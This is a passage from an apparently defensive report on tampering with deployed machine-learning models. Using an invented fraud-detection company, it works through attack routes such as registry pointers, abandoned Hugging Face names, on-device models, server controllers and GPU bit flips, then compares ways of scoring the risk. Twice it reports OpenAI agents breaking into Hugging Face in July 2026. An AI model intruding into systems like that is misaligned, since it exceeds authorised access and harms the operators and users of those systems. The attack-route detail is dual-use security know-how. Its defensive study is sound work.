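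The SEC alleges that the changes made Wu's models largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. This may help explain how the scheme lasted almost two years, since forecasts copied from good models are still good, and a check on accuracy alone would probably not have raised an alarm. The alleged harm arose because the firm thought the forecasts were independent and so traded in amounts and concentrations that it had not intended.

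Two Sigma dismissed Wu in 2024. Neither announcement explains how he was able to change released models, or whether the firm has since made this impossible. In the fraud company, a data scientist could also change a released model if the registry allowed changes to approved versions, and could use the same permission to restore the original file as soon as an investigation began.

The next table sets the cases against the three requirements. Only the announcements about Wu allege that somebody altered a model in use.

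| Case | Access the attacker needs | What remains open | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage token | A public link | Whether a production system would load the file | Yes, token revoked |
| Exposed container registries | An internet connection | Whether production still used the packages | Depends on each owner |
| MLflow overwrite flaw | A low-privileged account | Whether a load event would follow | Yes, in a later version |
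| Vertex AI bucket names | No account | Whether a deployed model came from the bucket | Yes |
| TorchServe management interface | A network connection to the interface | Whether the application would use the new model | Yes, if the operator also sets the address list |
| Triton memory flaws | The ability to send requests | Whether the change would outlast a rebuild | Yes |
| Two Sigma | An employee's permissions | Nothing, if the allegations are true | Employee dismissed, technical fix unknown |

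### A read-only bucket with a writable pointer

Suppose the fraud company reorganises its storage so that the bucket keeps every approved version and nobody can change a stored version. A small separate file, the pointer, names the version that the hosts should load. The engineers on call can edit the pointer to go back quickly to an older version if a release fails. An intruder then takes over one of these engineers' accounts.

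The intruder cannot write to any copy of the model, but they can choose which copy production reads. The first requirement, as worded above, misses this path because it covers only write access. If the pointer accepts only version numbers from the bucket, the intruder can bring back version 7, or whichever old version misses the most stolen cards. If the company also keeps rejected candidates in the bucket, the intruder may have worse models to choose from. If the pointer accepts any address, the intruder can direct the hosts to a file of their own, despite the bucket's read-only setting.

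The first requirement should therefore be widened to cover an attacker who can write either to a copy that production will read or to whatever determines which copy that is. The other two requirements stay as they are. The hosts read the pointer when they restart, and the next release undoes the intruder's change by moving the pointer to the new version.

MLflow's registry stores pointers of this kind and has twice failed to check them properly. Corgea's *MLflow allows an unauthenticated remote attacker to read arbitrary files* describes how an outsider could record any location on the server's disk as the source of a model version, because a particular tag on the request made MLflow skip its check. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69148* describes how a logged-in user could create a version of their own model that pointed to another user's private files. Both flaws let an attacker read files but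 not replace a model. To change any decisions, the attacker would also have needed a serving program to load the entry they created.

If the fraud-detection company's hosts were set to load the newest version of the model instead of a named one, anyone who could add a version could change the model in use without editing the pointer or overwriting a file. The company has to let somebody add versions in order to release new models, so a review that covers only who can overwrite existing files would miss this path.

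## Access paths through suppliers, user devices and hardware

The fraud company manages every account that can add a version to its registry, so it can find out who holds them. If it downloaded a ready-made model from an outside site, ran a model on its customers' phones or rented computers that it shared with strangers, other people could change the model without an account at the company. Even a complete list of the company's own permissions would not include them.

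### An abandoned name at a supplier

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models. Programs usually request a model there by the author's account name and the model's name. A production system that fetches its model this way loads whatever the owner of that account is offering at the time.

The account name from which a program downloads a model can pass to a new owner. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a study for Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that a Hugging Face account name became available again once its owner deleted the account. A stranger could then register the name and upload a model under the old model's name, and every program that still requested the old model would download the new one.

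The study illustrates this with an invented dental company whose model detects cavities in images. If the company deletes its account without moving the model, requests for the model fail until somebody registers the name. If another firm buys the company and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. But once someone deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name, and the stranger's model then takes priority over the redirect.

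The redirect makes the takeover harder to notice because users see no interruption. A plain deletion gives some warning, but only to operators who try to fetch the model during the gap. A host that already has the model in memory may not request it again until it next loads the model, and by then the stranger may have uploaded a replacement.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the takeover on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue, and Google marks those it has verified for deployment with a green tick. Several verified models came from deleted accounts. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection to their own server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container, which had limited access within Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's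 Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the endpoint (the service that answers requests for predictions) and so gained initial access to the user's cloud environment. They later removed the harmful code from both models.

Kaggle, Google's data-science site, also listed several models whose names a stranger could take over, so an operator can be exposed without dealing with Hugging Face. On GitHub, the researchers found thousands of open-source projects that referred to such names, sometimes in a default setting that a user might never look at. Unit 42 reports no takeovers by criminals and does not estimate how many of the projects run in production.

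The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. If the scan checks only whether the account exists, it would miss a name that a stranger had registered since the previous scan. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but their study describes no change by either company. In September 2025 they still considered the underlying problem unsolved.

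If a stranger takes over a model's name, developers can avoid loading the stranger's files by requesting a specific commit, as Unit 42 recommends. A commit is a saved state of the model's files with its own identifier. The identifier depends on the files' contents, so the stranger can't attach it to different files. A label such as "version 1" would not give the same protection, because the new owner could create the same label. Unit 42 also recommends that operators of sensitive systems scan the model and then keep their own copy.

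| Event at the supplier | Fetching by name | Fetching a fixed commit | Loading the operator's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author publishes an update | The update loads | The chosen version loads | The copy loads |
| The author deletes the account | The fetch fails | The fetch fails | The copy loads |
| A stranger takes over the name | The stranger's model loads | The fetch fails, unless the stranger has restored the original files | The copy loads |

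With its own copy, the operator is back to asking who can write to its own storage, which it can answer.

If the fraud company had approved a model from Hugging Face and its hosts fetched it by name at every start, a takeover would be tampering in the strict sense, because the hosts would load an unauthorised file after approval. If the company chose the model from a catalogue only after the takeover, it would instead be adopting a malicious model. Fetching a fixed version would not help in that case, because that version would already be the stranger's.

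An attacker who broke into the supplier itself would not need to take over an abandoned name. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. Neither Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) nor ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* mentions whether the agents altered or could have altered stored models, so neither article is evidence that the models were safe.

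### Models on users' devices

An operator that puts its classifier inside a phone app leaves a copy of the model file on each user's phone. Suppose the fraud-detection company's app scored each payment on the customer's phone and sent the company only the result. A fraudster could replace the model on their own phone, where the company's access rules don't apply, with one that gave every payment a score of 0.01.

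A phone's owner has little reason to attack a model that serves only them, such as one that sorts their photos. Malware on the phone and a doctored copy of the app from an unofficial app store are likelier threats.

In the best-known measurement, from 2021, an attack called DeepPayload compromised 54 of 116 real Android apps (47%) by adding a trigger detector to the model in each app. These figures are reported in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026). They don't measure the share of users affected, because an attacker still has to get the altered app onto a phone. The review cites no newer count of apps whose models an attacker could alter, so the 2021 result doesn't show how many are exposed today.

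In a 2023 study covered by the same review, attackers added code that altered images before they reached the model, without changing the model itself. The attack worked in about 82% of 320 apps built with the toolkit MLKit and required no knowledge of the model. If the app's own code prepares the images, this falls outside the strict definition of tampering, and the model file would still match the approved copy exactly.

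Other researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Their work shows that an attacker could often obtain a model file and prepare a changed version at leisure, but not that anyone could overwrite the models on other people's phones.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed research published from 2019 to 2025 and selected 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. They count 27 defence papers on theft of the model or other intellectual property, and only three on integrity, the category that includes tampering. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Their tables list tampering among the threats for at least five defences, so the count of three seems to reflect each paper's main aim. Their search for defence papers also used terms such as "obfuscation" and "privacy-preserving", but not "integrity" or "tampering". An operator choosing protection for a model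 on phones still has reason to ask whether a product prevents people from changing the model or only from copying it.

### Weights changed through a server's controllers

The attack in HAMLOCK depended on a malicious chip manufacturer. Attackers can also change weights on ordinary hardware after the serving program has loaded a clean file.

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated remote tampering with chatbot weights on an Nvidia computing platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In one case, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium said the attack took less than a minute and gave the user no sign of it.

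The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches either a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that helps to run a data centre, or a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer through which administrators manage a server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. With access to the DPU, the attacker can read and change the code and data in the machine's memory, including the model.

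An Nvidia spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. This doesn't contradict Eclypsium's findings, because a well-known attack still works where those protections are off. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, also thought the attack was fundamentally the same as others that access memory directly, and saw no reason to doubt the results.

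CNN's report does not include a success rate or an estimate of how many data centres leave the relevant settings off. Each operator needs to find out whether its own servers have these settings on, and has to ask the provider if the servers are rented.

A controller may be easier to reach than it sounds. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities in BMC software and nine working exploits. According to Scripps News, the researcher HD Moore disclosed further BMC flaws in summer 2026 that could give an attacker the access Eclypsium's method needs. A list of only the administrators with logins on the fraud company's six hosts would omit anyone else who could reach the hosts' controllers.

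### Flipped bits in graphics memory

Many operators run neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In some kinds of memory, a program that reads one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly can make neighbouring cells leak charge until a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The program can do this without permission to write to the cells that change. Security researchers call this Rowhammer and have studied it for years in the memory of ordinary processors.

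Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used Rowhammer to flip bits in the weights of five image classifiers on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, with error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, turned off. The attacker looked for memory cells whose bits it could flip in its own share of the memory, then released that memory so that the victim's weights would be stored there.

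The researchers found eight bits they could flip and tried four of them on the five classifiers, which had 16-bit weights. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet50 and the average for all five.

| Bit that flipped | ResNet50, before and after | Average of five models, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit, first cell | 80.26% to 0.08% | 71.26% to 0.08% |
| Highest exponent bit, second cell | 80.26% to 0.02% | 71.26% to 0.09% |
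| Lowest fraction bit | 80.26% to 80.24% | 71.26% to 71.24% |
| A higher fraction bit | 80.26% to 80.24% | 71.26% to 71.24% |

The number format explains the difference. A 16-bit weight normally has the value

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

where e is the exponent and m the fraction. The highest bit of e counts for 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps everything it is added to. The two fraction bits count for 1 and 64 in m, so they raise a weight by at most about 0.1% and 6.25%. The test has 1,000 categories, which means that guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The damaged classifiers were no better than that.

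Each result is the worst of 50 attempts, with the flip landing on a different weight each time. This selection exaggerates the danger less than one might expect, because with the first cell in the table, the classifiers had lost more than 99% of their original accuracy, on average, after eight attempts. But the attacker did not choose which weight to change, so the method suits sabotage much better than a hidden backdoor. A fraud-detection model that started guessing would probably attract attention on the first day.

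The attack also had limits. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. With 32-bit weights, none of the flips they found landed on the highest exponent bit. Cloud operators are the users most at risk because their customers may share a GPU, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia urged customers to turn on error correction. On the A6000, error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

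Two later papers from the same university weaken these reassurances. In *GPUBreach*, with error correction still off, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the tables that keep each program to its own part of GPU memory, which gave the attacker's program access to all of that memory. They then changed a single instruction in a mathematical library that the classifiers used, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights were unchanged, so comparing them with the approved file would not have detected the attack. An attacker with this access could presumably also write chosen weights, rather than only damaging them at random. The researchers also took over the whole machine from an ordinary program on its GPU, so an operator could be vulnerable even if it shares its GPUs with no other customer.

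*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction can fail to stop bit-flip attacks on GPUs. With error correction off, four GPU models produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 work. With it on, the researchers could still crash an A6000 about once an hour and gain higher privileges. These are the two attacks they list for protected GPUs, and neither demonstrates changed model weights. Error correction is still worth having because it repairs single flips, but operators can no longer rely on it alone.

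### Why the stored file looks correct

Eclypsium's method and the bit flips both leave the file on disk unchanged, so a hash or signature check that passed before the host loaded the file will still pass afterwards.

A restart brings back the correct weights, but the attacker may still be able to repeat the change. An attacker who can alter code in memory, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, might even change the program that performs the check.

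To notice either kind of change, the operator has to examine the running model, for instance by sending it test payments with known scores. Such a test would probably reveal a flipped exponent bit, but it would miss a backdoor that reacts to one rare trigger unless a test payment happened to contain that trigger.

### Position and reach

The routes differ greatly in where the attacker has to be and in how many deployments one success affects.

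| Route | Position the attacker needs | What one success reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned supplier name | An account at the supplier under the old name | Every system that fetches the model by that name afterwards |
| Model on a user's device | Ownership of the device, or malware able to change the app's files | One device |
| Doctored app | A way to get users to install it | Every device that installs it |
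| Server controller | Network access to the controller, with protections off | The models in that server's memory, until they reload |
| GPU bit flips | Permission to run a program on the same GPU | The copy in that GPU's memory, until it reloads |

Taking over an abandoned name requires no access to any victim's systems and can reach many operators at once. But the attacker can use only names that their owners have given up, and has little control over who still fetches them. The method therefore suits an attacker for whom any victim will do. A gang that wants one particular company to accept its stolen cards gains nothing from access to other companies.

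For that gang, a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) may be the better target, even though each controller gives access to only one of the six hosts. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can provide lasting access to "an entire fleet of devices". If the gang could exploit the same weakness in all six controllers, it could change every copy of the model without accessing the bucket.

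## Scoring the threat with severity scales and risk matrices

The fraud company now has more attack routes than it can close at once, from a data scientist's password to the controllers of its six hosts. Scoring methods are meant to rank them, and one entry from the register is enough to compare the methods. In that entry, an intruder uses a data scientist's stolen account to replace the approved fraud model in the registry before the release job copies it, and after the next restart the hosts let stolen cards through.

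This entry describes a threat. The vulnerability is the flaw that allows it, here a registry in which any data scientist can overwrite an approved version. The risk depends on both how likely the threat is and how much harm it would do. The methods do not all score the same thing, and a team that overlooks this can easily mistake a severe flaw for a large risk.

| Method | What it scores | Result |
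|---|---|---|
| DREAD | A threat, by its damage and how easy it is to carry out | An average out of 10 |
| CVSS | The severity of a vulnerability | A score out of 10, with a label |
| Severity labels | The severity of a vulnerability in a given kind of product | A label such as Critical or Low |
| Likelihood-by-impact matrix | A risk | A cell in a grid, sometimes with a number |

### One threat, two DREAD scores

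DREAD is a Microsoft method that averages five ratings. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) traces it to Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team and to a 2003 book by Howard and LeBlanc. Suppose the fraud company's security engineer and registry administrator separately rate the stolen-account threat from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Question | Engineer | Administrator |
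|---|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | How much harm would the attack do? | 9 | 6 |
| Reproducibility | How reliably does the attack work? | 9 | 9 |
| Exploitability | How little work and access does the attack take? | 4 | 2 |
| Affected users | How many users would it affect? | 10 | 10 |
| Discoverability | How easily would an attacker find the weakness? | 3 | 1 |
| Average | | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Both sets of ratings are defensible. The engineer expects weeks of losses before anyone notices, while the administrator expects the banks to complain within days. They agree on reproducibility because a replaced file affects every payment once the hosts have loaded it. LeBlanc explains on a Microsoft page that reproducibility, which he calls reliability, leaves out whatever the attacker needs beforehand. That counts under exploitability, where the worst case is an anonymous attack that a script can carry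 out. An attack that needs a login rates lower, though the engineer thinks stolen logins are common. On discoverability, the administrator points out that outsiders can't see the registry, and the engineer replies that anyone who gets in will soon notice that approved versions aren't locked.

If the company treated every score of 7 or more as urgent, it would act immediately based on the engineer's ratings but postpone the same threat based on the administrator's. LeBlanc calls discoverability perhaps the most controversial of the five ratings, but leaving it out would only reduce the gap between the two averages from 1.4 to 1.25. The averages would become 8.0 and 6.75, still on either side of 7.

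According to Beyer, DREAD fell out of favour because it was subjective. Shostack + Friends Blog reports that DREAD gave Microsoft a second system for ranking bugs, and that the two systems repeatedly gave conflicting rankings. The company switched to a "bug bar", a list that sets out in advance how severe each kind of flaw is. Another problem, according to the blog, is that DREAD ignores how much work a fix takes. Loose permissions on a storage bucket are easy to correct, so their discoverability rating hardly matters. The same would be true of the fraud company's registry if a single setting could lock approved versions.

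The subjectivity of the ratings seems a better argument against averaging them than against using them. The engineer and the administrator disagree most about damage, and that disagreement depends on how soon the banks would complain. The company may be able to learn this from earlier faults in its fraud model. If the register contains only an average of 7.0 or 5.6, nobody reading it will know that this question needs checking.

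### CVSS: from 4.9 to 9.9

Public databases of software flaws normally use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate severity. The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, describes the base score as a measure of severity that stays constant over time and assumes a reasonable worst case across different environments. The base score therefore does not account for how often attackers are likely to try.

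Version 3.1 has eight ratings, and each choice has a fixed numerical value. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives this formula for a flaw whose effects stay within one component:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

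C, I and A stand for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 for high harm and 0 for none. AV is the attack vector, which is 0.85 for an attack over a network. AC is the attack's complexity, which is 0.77 if the attack needs no special conditions. UI is user interaction, which is 0.85 if nobody else has to do anything. PR is the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, which is 0.62 for low privileges and 0.27 for high ones.

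Replacing the fraud model harms integrity, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.595. If the attacker needs high privileges, exploitability is 1.235, and the total of 4.830 rounds up to 4.9. If the attacker needs only low privileges, exploitability rises to 2.835 and the score rises to 6.5. If the company stores its model in a format that can run code, the attacker can harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact is then 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.873, and the score with low privileges is 8.8. Switching to a format that holds only numbers would lower the score to 6.5 again.

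The remaining ratings are harder to choose. The intruder has to wait for the release job and a restart, which a team might count as user interaction (UI), much as GitLab's entry for the MLflow overwrite flaw includes action by another user. Doing so would lower the UI value to 0.62. The eighth rating, Scope, records whether a flaw in one component harms others. Here the flaw is in the registry and the harm occurs on the hosts. If the team rates Scope as "changed", a different formula applies and the value for low privileges rises to 0.68.

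| Ratings the team chooses | Score | CVSS label |
|---|---|---|
| High privileges, integrity only | 4.9 | Medium |
| Low privileges, integrity only | 6.5 | Medium |
| Low privileges, integrity only, user interaction | 5.7 | Medium |
| Low privileges, integrity only, Scope changed | 7.7 | High |
| Low privileges, all three harms | 8.8 | High |
| Low privileges, all three harms, Scope changed | 9.9 | Critical |

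Some of this spread reflects real differences, since a file that can run code is more dangerous than one that can't. The rest comes from how the team reads the definitions. An ordinary data scientist's login probably counts as low privileges, but permission to write to a production registry could reasonably be considered high. A score of 9.9 also has a real precedent. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists an authorisation flaw in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning with exactly the ratings in the last row.

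None of these scores reflects how hard it is to steal a data scientist's password, because the privileges rating takes the attacker's access to the account as given. A base score also doesn't depend on what the model is for, so a fraud classifier and a program that sorts holiday photos could both get 6.5. CVSS lets a company adjust the score for its own circumstances. If the company using the fraud classifier rates integrity as especially important, the environmental formula multiplies the integrity value by 1.5, raising the score from 6.5 to 8.3.

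FIRST released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023, according to NVD. It replaced the formula with a method that starts from expert comparisons. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, which experts then put in order (FIRST, 2023). A team now looks up its score in a table, as CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, notes in its own version of the scheme.

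Version 4.0 also drops Scope. anpa1200's *v3.1 vs v4.0* shows that teams now rate harm to other systems separately. The fraud company would record one integrity rating for the registry and another for the hosts, which suits a model file much better than a single yes-or-no rating. The company would still have to decide how many privileges a data scientist has. Version 4.0 calculates the base score using the worst case for attackers' activity until the team enters something more specific, so a company that never updates that rating will treat a rarely used attack like one that criminals use every day.

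### How far CVSS raters agree

The best evidence on disagreement between scorers comes from *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), in which 196 CVSS users each rated four flaws under version 3.1. Several of the flaws raised the same scoring questions as tampering with a model file, though none involved one.

In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs when somebody visits it. The official guidance counts the visit as user interaction, and 58% of the participants agreed. Their agreement with one another was 0.02 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A rater faces much the same question when an attacker plants a model file and waits for a host to load it. One participant said that asking ten people about Scope would give "10 coin tosses", and participants split about 60 to 40 on Scope for each of the five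 flaws that the researchers examined.

Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity label. In total, 51 of the 118 labels changed (43%). The participants had no new information about the flaws, so a company that rescored its risk register every year could see severity labels change even if its systems had not.

These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement. Wunder and colleagues chose ratings and flaws that experienced users had found contentious, and participants worked alone, whereas more than half said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work. But other comparisons still show substantial differences. In a 2015 study of version 2 by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, 38% of ratings fell into a different severity band from NVD's. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend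 Micro, Inc* (2025) reports 78.9% agreement between the security company Trend Micro and NVD's analysts. In one disagreement, Trend Micro thought the attacker needed low privileges, while NVD thought the attacker needed none.

The CVSS formula itself seems to contribute little to the problem. The public draft of NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared the formula's scores with the recorded opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. The two differed by 0.13 points on average and never by more than 0.40. This partly answers critics who say that nobody has justified the formula, but it shows only that the formula reproduces those experts' opinions. The study did not test whether high scores go with large losses.

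In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, people who had used CVSS for longer did no better, but those who consulted the official documents while rating did. About 30% had never read them. The fraud company could therefore make its ratings more consistent by writing a page of its own rules, such as "a data scientist's account counts as low privileges" and "a restart does not count as user interaction". These rules would make entries in the same register comparable, though the ratings could still be wrong.

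They would not stop a rater who decides on a score first and then picks ratings to match. One participant admitted to choosing "physical" as the attack vector arbitrarily, because it produced the low score that seemed right for the flaw. This is a good reason to record the ratings and their justifications next to the score.

FIRST emphasises that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. Even so, 56% of the participants used it in their risk assessments and 59% used it to decide what to fix first. For model files, prioritising fixes by CVSS score can put a severe flaw in a forgotten test registry above a milder one in the production registry.

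### Severity labels

A bug bar rates severity without arithmetic. Microsoft's ordinary scale uses the labels Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine learning supplement to the company's bug bar, and in August 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a classification with three new categories for AI systems. One of them, inference manipulation, covers flaws that let an attacker manipulate a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. The stolen-account threat falls outside this category because the intruder replaces the model.

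In its guidance on AI risk assessment, Microsoft bases severity on what the model is used for and advises that systems that were critical before they included machine learning should stay critical. It describes these ratings as a guide to decisions, not a list of required actions. The fraud model decides on every card payment, which points to a label of Critical. But Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, and the intruder needs a stolen login, which could lower the label to Important. A team could defend either, but it would only have to choose between two neighbouring labels instead of debating a five-point range of scores.

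Labels are harder to compare between companies. Red Hat, which sells enterprise software, uses the same four words for AI flaws but defines them differently. Its Critical label covers easily exploited flaws that let an attacker modify other users' data without anyone else's involvement. If the attack needs user interaction, the label is Important. Flaws that lead to data poisoning are Low. On this scale, overwriting a colleague's approved model could rank near the top and poisoning its training data at the bottom, although both attacks can produce the same weights. The fraud company should check what a supplier means by a label before copying it into its register.

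### Likelihood-by-impact matrices

A risk matrix includes likelihood, which CVSS leaves out. The team rates how likely a threat is and how much harm it would do, then finds the cell where the two ratings meet. Two of the frameworks that adapt STRIDE to machine learning use such a matrix, but their ratings for model tampering are very different.

Zhang and colleagues mark the likelihood of each threat to their pedestrian-detection system with a letter and its impact with a colour. A security engineer rates likelihood from known attack patterns, and the system's architect rates impact. They rate the likelihood of tampering as medium for all three data stores. The highest impact level includes injury and substantial financial loss, so on this scale the stolen-account threat would have medium likelihood and high impact.

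The framework does not combine the two ratings into one number, which preserves information but leaves the ranking to the team. It also separates the threats poorly. Of the 16 elements in the diagram, 14 have a medium likelihood of tampering and the other two a high one, so the ratings would not help a company decide which store to protect first.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, whose 2026 framework is also called STRIDE-AI, multiply:

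risk = likelihood × impact

Both ratings run from 1 to 5. Their product is Low at 5 or less, Medium from 6 to 11, High from 12 to 19, and Critical at 20 or more. The matrix caption instead defines Critical as above 20, which would include only 5 × 5. The threshold in the text is presumably the intended one, because the paper rates a product of exactly 20 as Critical in its case study.

Likelihood in this framework depends on the resources, skill and tools that an attack requires. Attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, such as weight poisoning, get a likelihood of 1. Under the multiplication rule, a threat with that likelihood cannot score more than 5, so weight poisoning is rated Low even if its impact is catastrophic.

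That rating doesn't fit the stolen-account threat. Building a quiet backdoor takes skill, but an intruder with write access needs very little skill to restore an old version of the model or lower a single bias. A team might reasonably rate the likelihood of such a crude attack at 3, which gives 3 × 5 = 15, or High. The register should have separate entries for crude and skilled changes, or at least note which one the rating describes.

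### Multiplying ranks

A more general objection to multiplying the scores is that the numbers 1 to 5 are ranks. They put threats in order but do not measure the distance between them, so an impact of 4 need not be twice as severe as an impact of 2. The product makes sense only if the numbers are proportional to the quantities they stand for, and in practice they seldom are.

Suppose the fraud company defines a likelihood score of 1 as once in 100 years, 3 as once in 10 years and 5 as once a year. An impact score of 1 means a loss of £1,000, 3 means £100,000 and 5 means £10 million. These scales are invented, but similar ones are not unusual, since companies need to cover both small and enormous losses with five steps.

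| Threat | Likelihood × impact | Label | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replaced fraud model | 1 × 5 = 5 | Low | £100,000 |
| A failed internal report | 5 × 1 = 5 | Low | £1,000 |
| A day without the payment system | 3 × 3 = 9 | Medium | £10,000 |

The replaced model and the failed report have the same score, although the replaced model costs 100 times as much on average. The outage scores higher than the replaced model but costs a tenth as much. If the company spent its budget in the order of the scores, it would deal with the outage first and might have no money left for the replaced model.

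Average losses can also understate a rare disaster. A company can easily absorb a loss of £1,000 every year, but a single loss of £10 million could close it, even if such a loss comes only once in a century.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a rough grid can fairly be called more honest than a calculation in pounds, but it does not need multiplication. The company can label each of the 25 cells directly and rule that no threat with an impact of 5 ranks below Medium. The stolen-account threat would then get a proper review even if everyone agreed that it was unlikely. This brings judgement back in, and people may disagree about the labels, but they have to settle this only once and can do so before they know which threats will fall in which cells.

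Someone still has to assign the impact and likelihood ratings. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the analyst and may vary between raters, and they plan a study with several assessors. Impact is much easier to base on evidence than likelihood. Marshall and colleagues advise teams to identify how their model could harm customers, and the fraud company can work out from its payment records what it would lose in a week if the model blocked nothing.

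### What can support a likelihood

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue provides a starting point because it distinguishes techniques that someone has demonstrated from those that attackers have used in real incidents. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible under certain conditions, and a real incident shows that someone thought the attack worth doing. Neither label measures how often attacks happen, because the catalogue doesn't count the companies that nobody attacked. One incident among ten companies would get the same label as one among ten million.

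Confirmed cases of attackers changing a deployed model's weights are scarce. The allegations against the Two Sigma employee come closest. Most other evidence is researchers' demonstrations, such as Lazarus, and flaws with no known victims.

The scarcity of known cases supports a low estimate of likelihood, but less strongly than it would for a crime that is easier to notice. Companies find out about ransomware because the criminals announce themselves. A fraud model that has been altered to miss one kind of stolen card looks much like a model that has become less accurate with age, and a company that restores the correct file without keeping a copy of the bad one will never know which it had. The alleged scheme at Two Sigma went on for almost two years, even though the firm's business depended on its models. There must therefore be more cases than are known, but nobody can say how many more.

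General statistics about attacks on AI are not much help in scoring this threat. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz cite a 2025 report in which HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection against adversarial attacks, said such attacks were increasing by 30% a year. That figure covers many kinds of attack and has no starting level, so a company cannot use it to estimate the chance that someone will overwrite its model.

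The strongest reason to raise old likelihood estimates is that AI systems can now do some of the attacker's work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which makes it hard to argue that a real intrusion always needs a skilled person at every step. The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, because a leading AI company built and ran those agents. Even so, a likelihood scale based on skill and public tools, like the one in the 2026 framework, goes out of date as tools improve. A rating of 1 for weight poisoning should include its date and an event that would prompt a review, such as the publication of a working tool.

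The fraud company's records are probably the best source for part of the estimate. It can count how often someone has stolen a staff login, and how many of those accounts could write to the registry. Suppose these counts suggest that an intruder will get into a data scientist's account about once in 10 years. The company would still mostly be guessing what the intruder would do next. The likelihood would be 3 on the invented scale if every intruder attacked the fraud model and succeeded, but 1 if only one in ten did.

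With an impact of 5, the multiplied score would range from 5 (Low) to 15 (High), depending entirely on a guess about the intruder's intentions. The company should record both the range and the guess in the register. A single midpoint score of 10 would look like a measurement, and later readers would have no reason to question it.

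## Ranking access paths and choosing defences

The stolen-account threat now has a likelihood between 1 and 3 in the fraud company's register, depending on a guess about what an intruder would do next. An attack tree breaks this guess into smaller ones that the company can check one at a time. It is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. An OR branch joins routes that are each enough on their own, while an AND branch joins steps that the attacker must all complete.

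### The arithmetic of three paths

Take as the goal that at least one production host loads a changed model within a year. The company considers three paths, with invented probabilities:

- **Stolen account:** an intruder steals a data scientist's access token (0.10) and can overwrite the approved version in the registry before the release job copies it (0.50).
- **Release job:** an intruder takes control of the release job (0.02) and needs nothing more.
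- **Host takeover:** an intruder takes over a serving host (0.03) and can write to a copy of the file that the host will load at its next start (0.40).

On an AND branch, the probabilities multiply if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another:

P(every step succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The stolen-account path comes to 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and the host path to 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012.

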